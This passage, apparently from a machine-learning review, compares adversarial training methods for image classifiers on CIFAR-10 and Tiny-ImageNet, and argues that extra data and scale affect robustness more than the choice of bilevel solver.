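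One method in the benchmark, FGSM-PCO, treats the prevention of catastrophic overfitting as a bilevel problem. Its standard accuracy is higher than that of PGD with averaging on all three datasets, but its robust accuracy is lower, and the gap in robustness widens as the task gets harder. On CIFAR-10 it gains 2.33 points of standard accuracy and loses 1.97 points under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet it gains 11.60 points and loses 8.53, which leaves it with little more than half the robust accuracy of PGD.

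An average over three runs can obscure one in which robustness collapsed. The fast method ELLE has a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 32.46% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. Its mean under 50-step PGD is 47.19%, so even a fairly long PGD attack can greatly overestimate robustness.

### The effect of data and scale

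Extra training images improve both accuracies by more than any of these solvers does. In the 2022 paper on ARoW, that method's standard accuracy rose from 82.53% to 89.31% with additional images collected by Carmon and colleagues, and its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.33% to 57.78%. For HAT, an older method, standard accuracy rose from 83.05% to 89.02% and AutoAttack accuracy from 49.60% to 57.67%. The runs with extra data used a PreActResNet-18 instead of a ResNet-18, but these networks are so similar that the images probably account for most of the gain. Images from a generative model can have a similar effect, as they did for DyART.

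A larger network helps less when the data and the training schedule stay the same. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments at 8/255, moving from PreActResNet-18 to the wide residual network raised FAST-BAT's standard accuracy by 1.69 points and its accuracy under PGD by 1.10. The same change at 16/255 lowered accuracy under PGD by 2.06 points. These runs lasted only 20 passes, so the larger network may do better with more training.

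The leading CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench combine large networks with far more data. Their robust accuracy at 8/255 is between 73% and 74%, about 23 points above the best PGD result in Pan and Yao's benchmark. At the same budget, DS-BLO beats PGD training by 1.16 points, and FAST-BAT does not beat seven-step PGD. The leaderboard gap is roughly twenty times the largest gain from a bilevel solver over multi-step PGD at this budget, but it can't be attributed to data alone because the leading models also differ in architecture and training time.

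Pan and Yao argue that some of the leaderboard progress may be an illusion. Leading models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images, so many that some may closely resemble the test images. Robust accuracy on the test set would then overstate robustness on new photographs. This is a good reason to exclude generated data when comparing training algorithms, as their benchmark does. The argument doesn't show how much of the 23-point gap would disappear on new photographs, but even after a large correction, data and scale would probably still affect robustness much more than the choice of solver.
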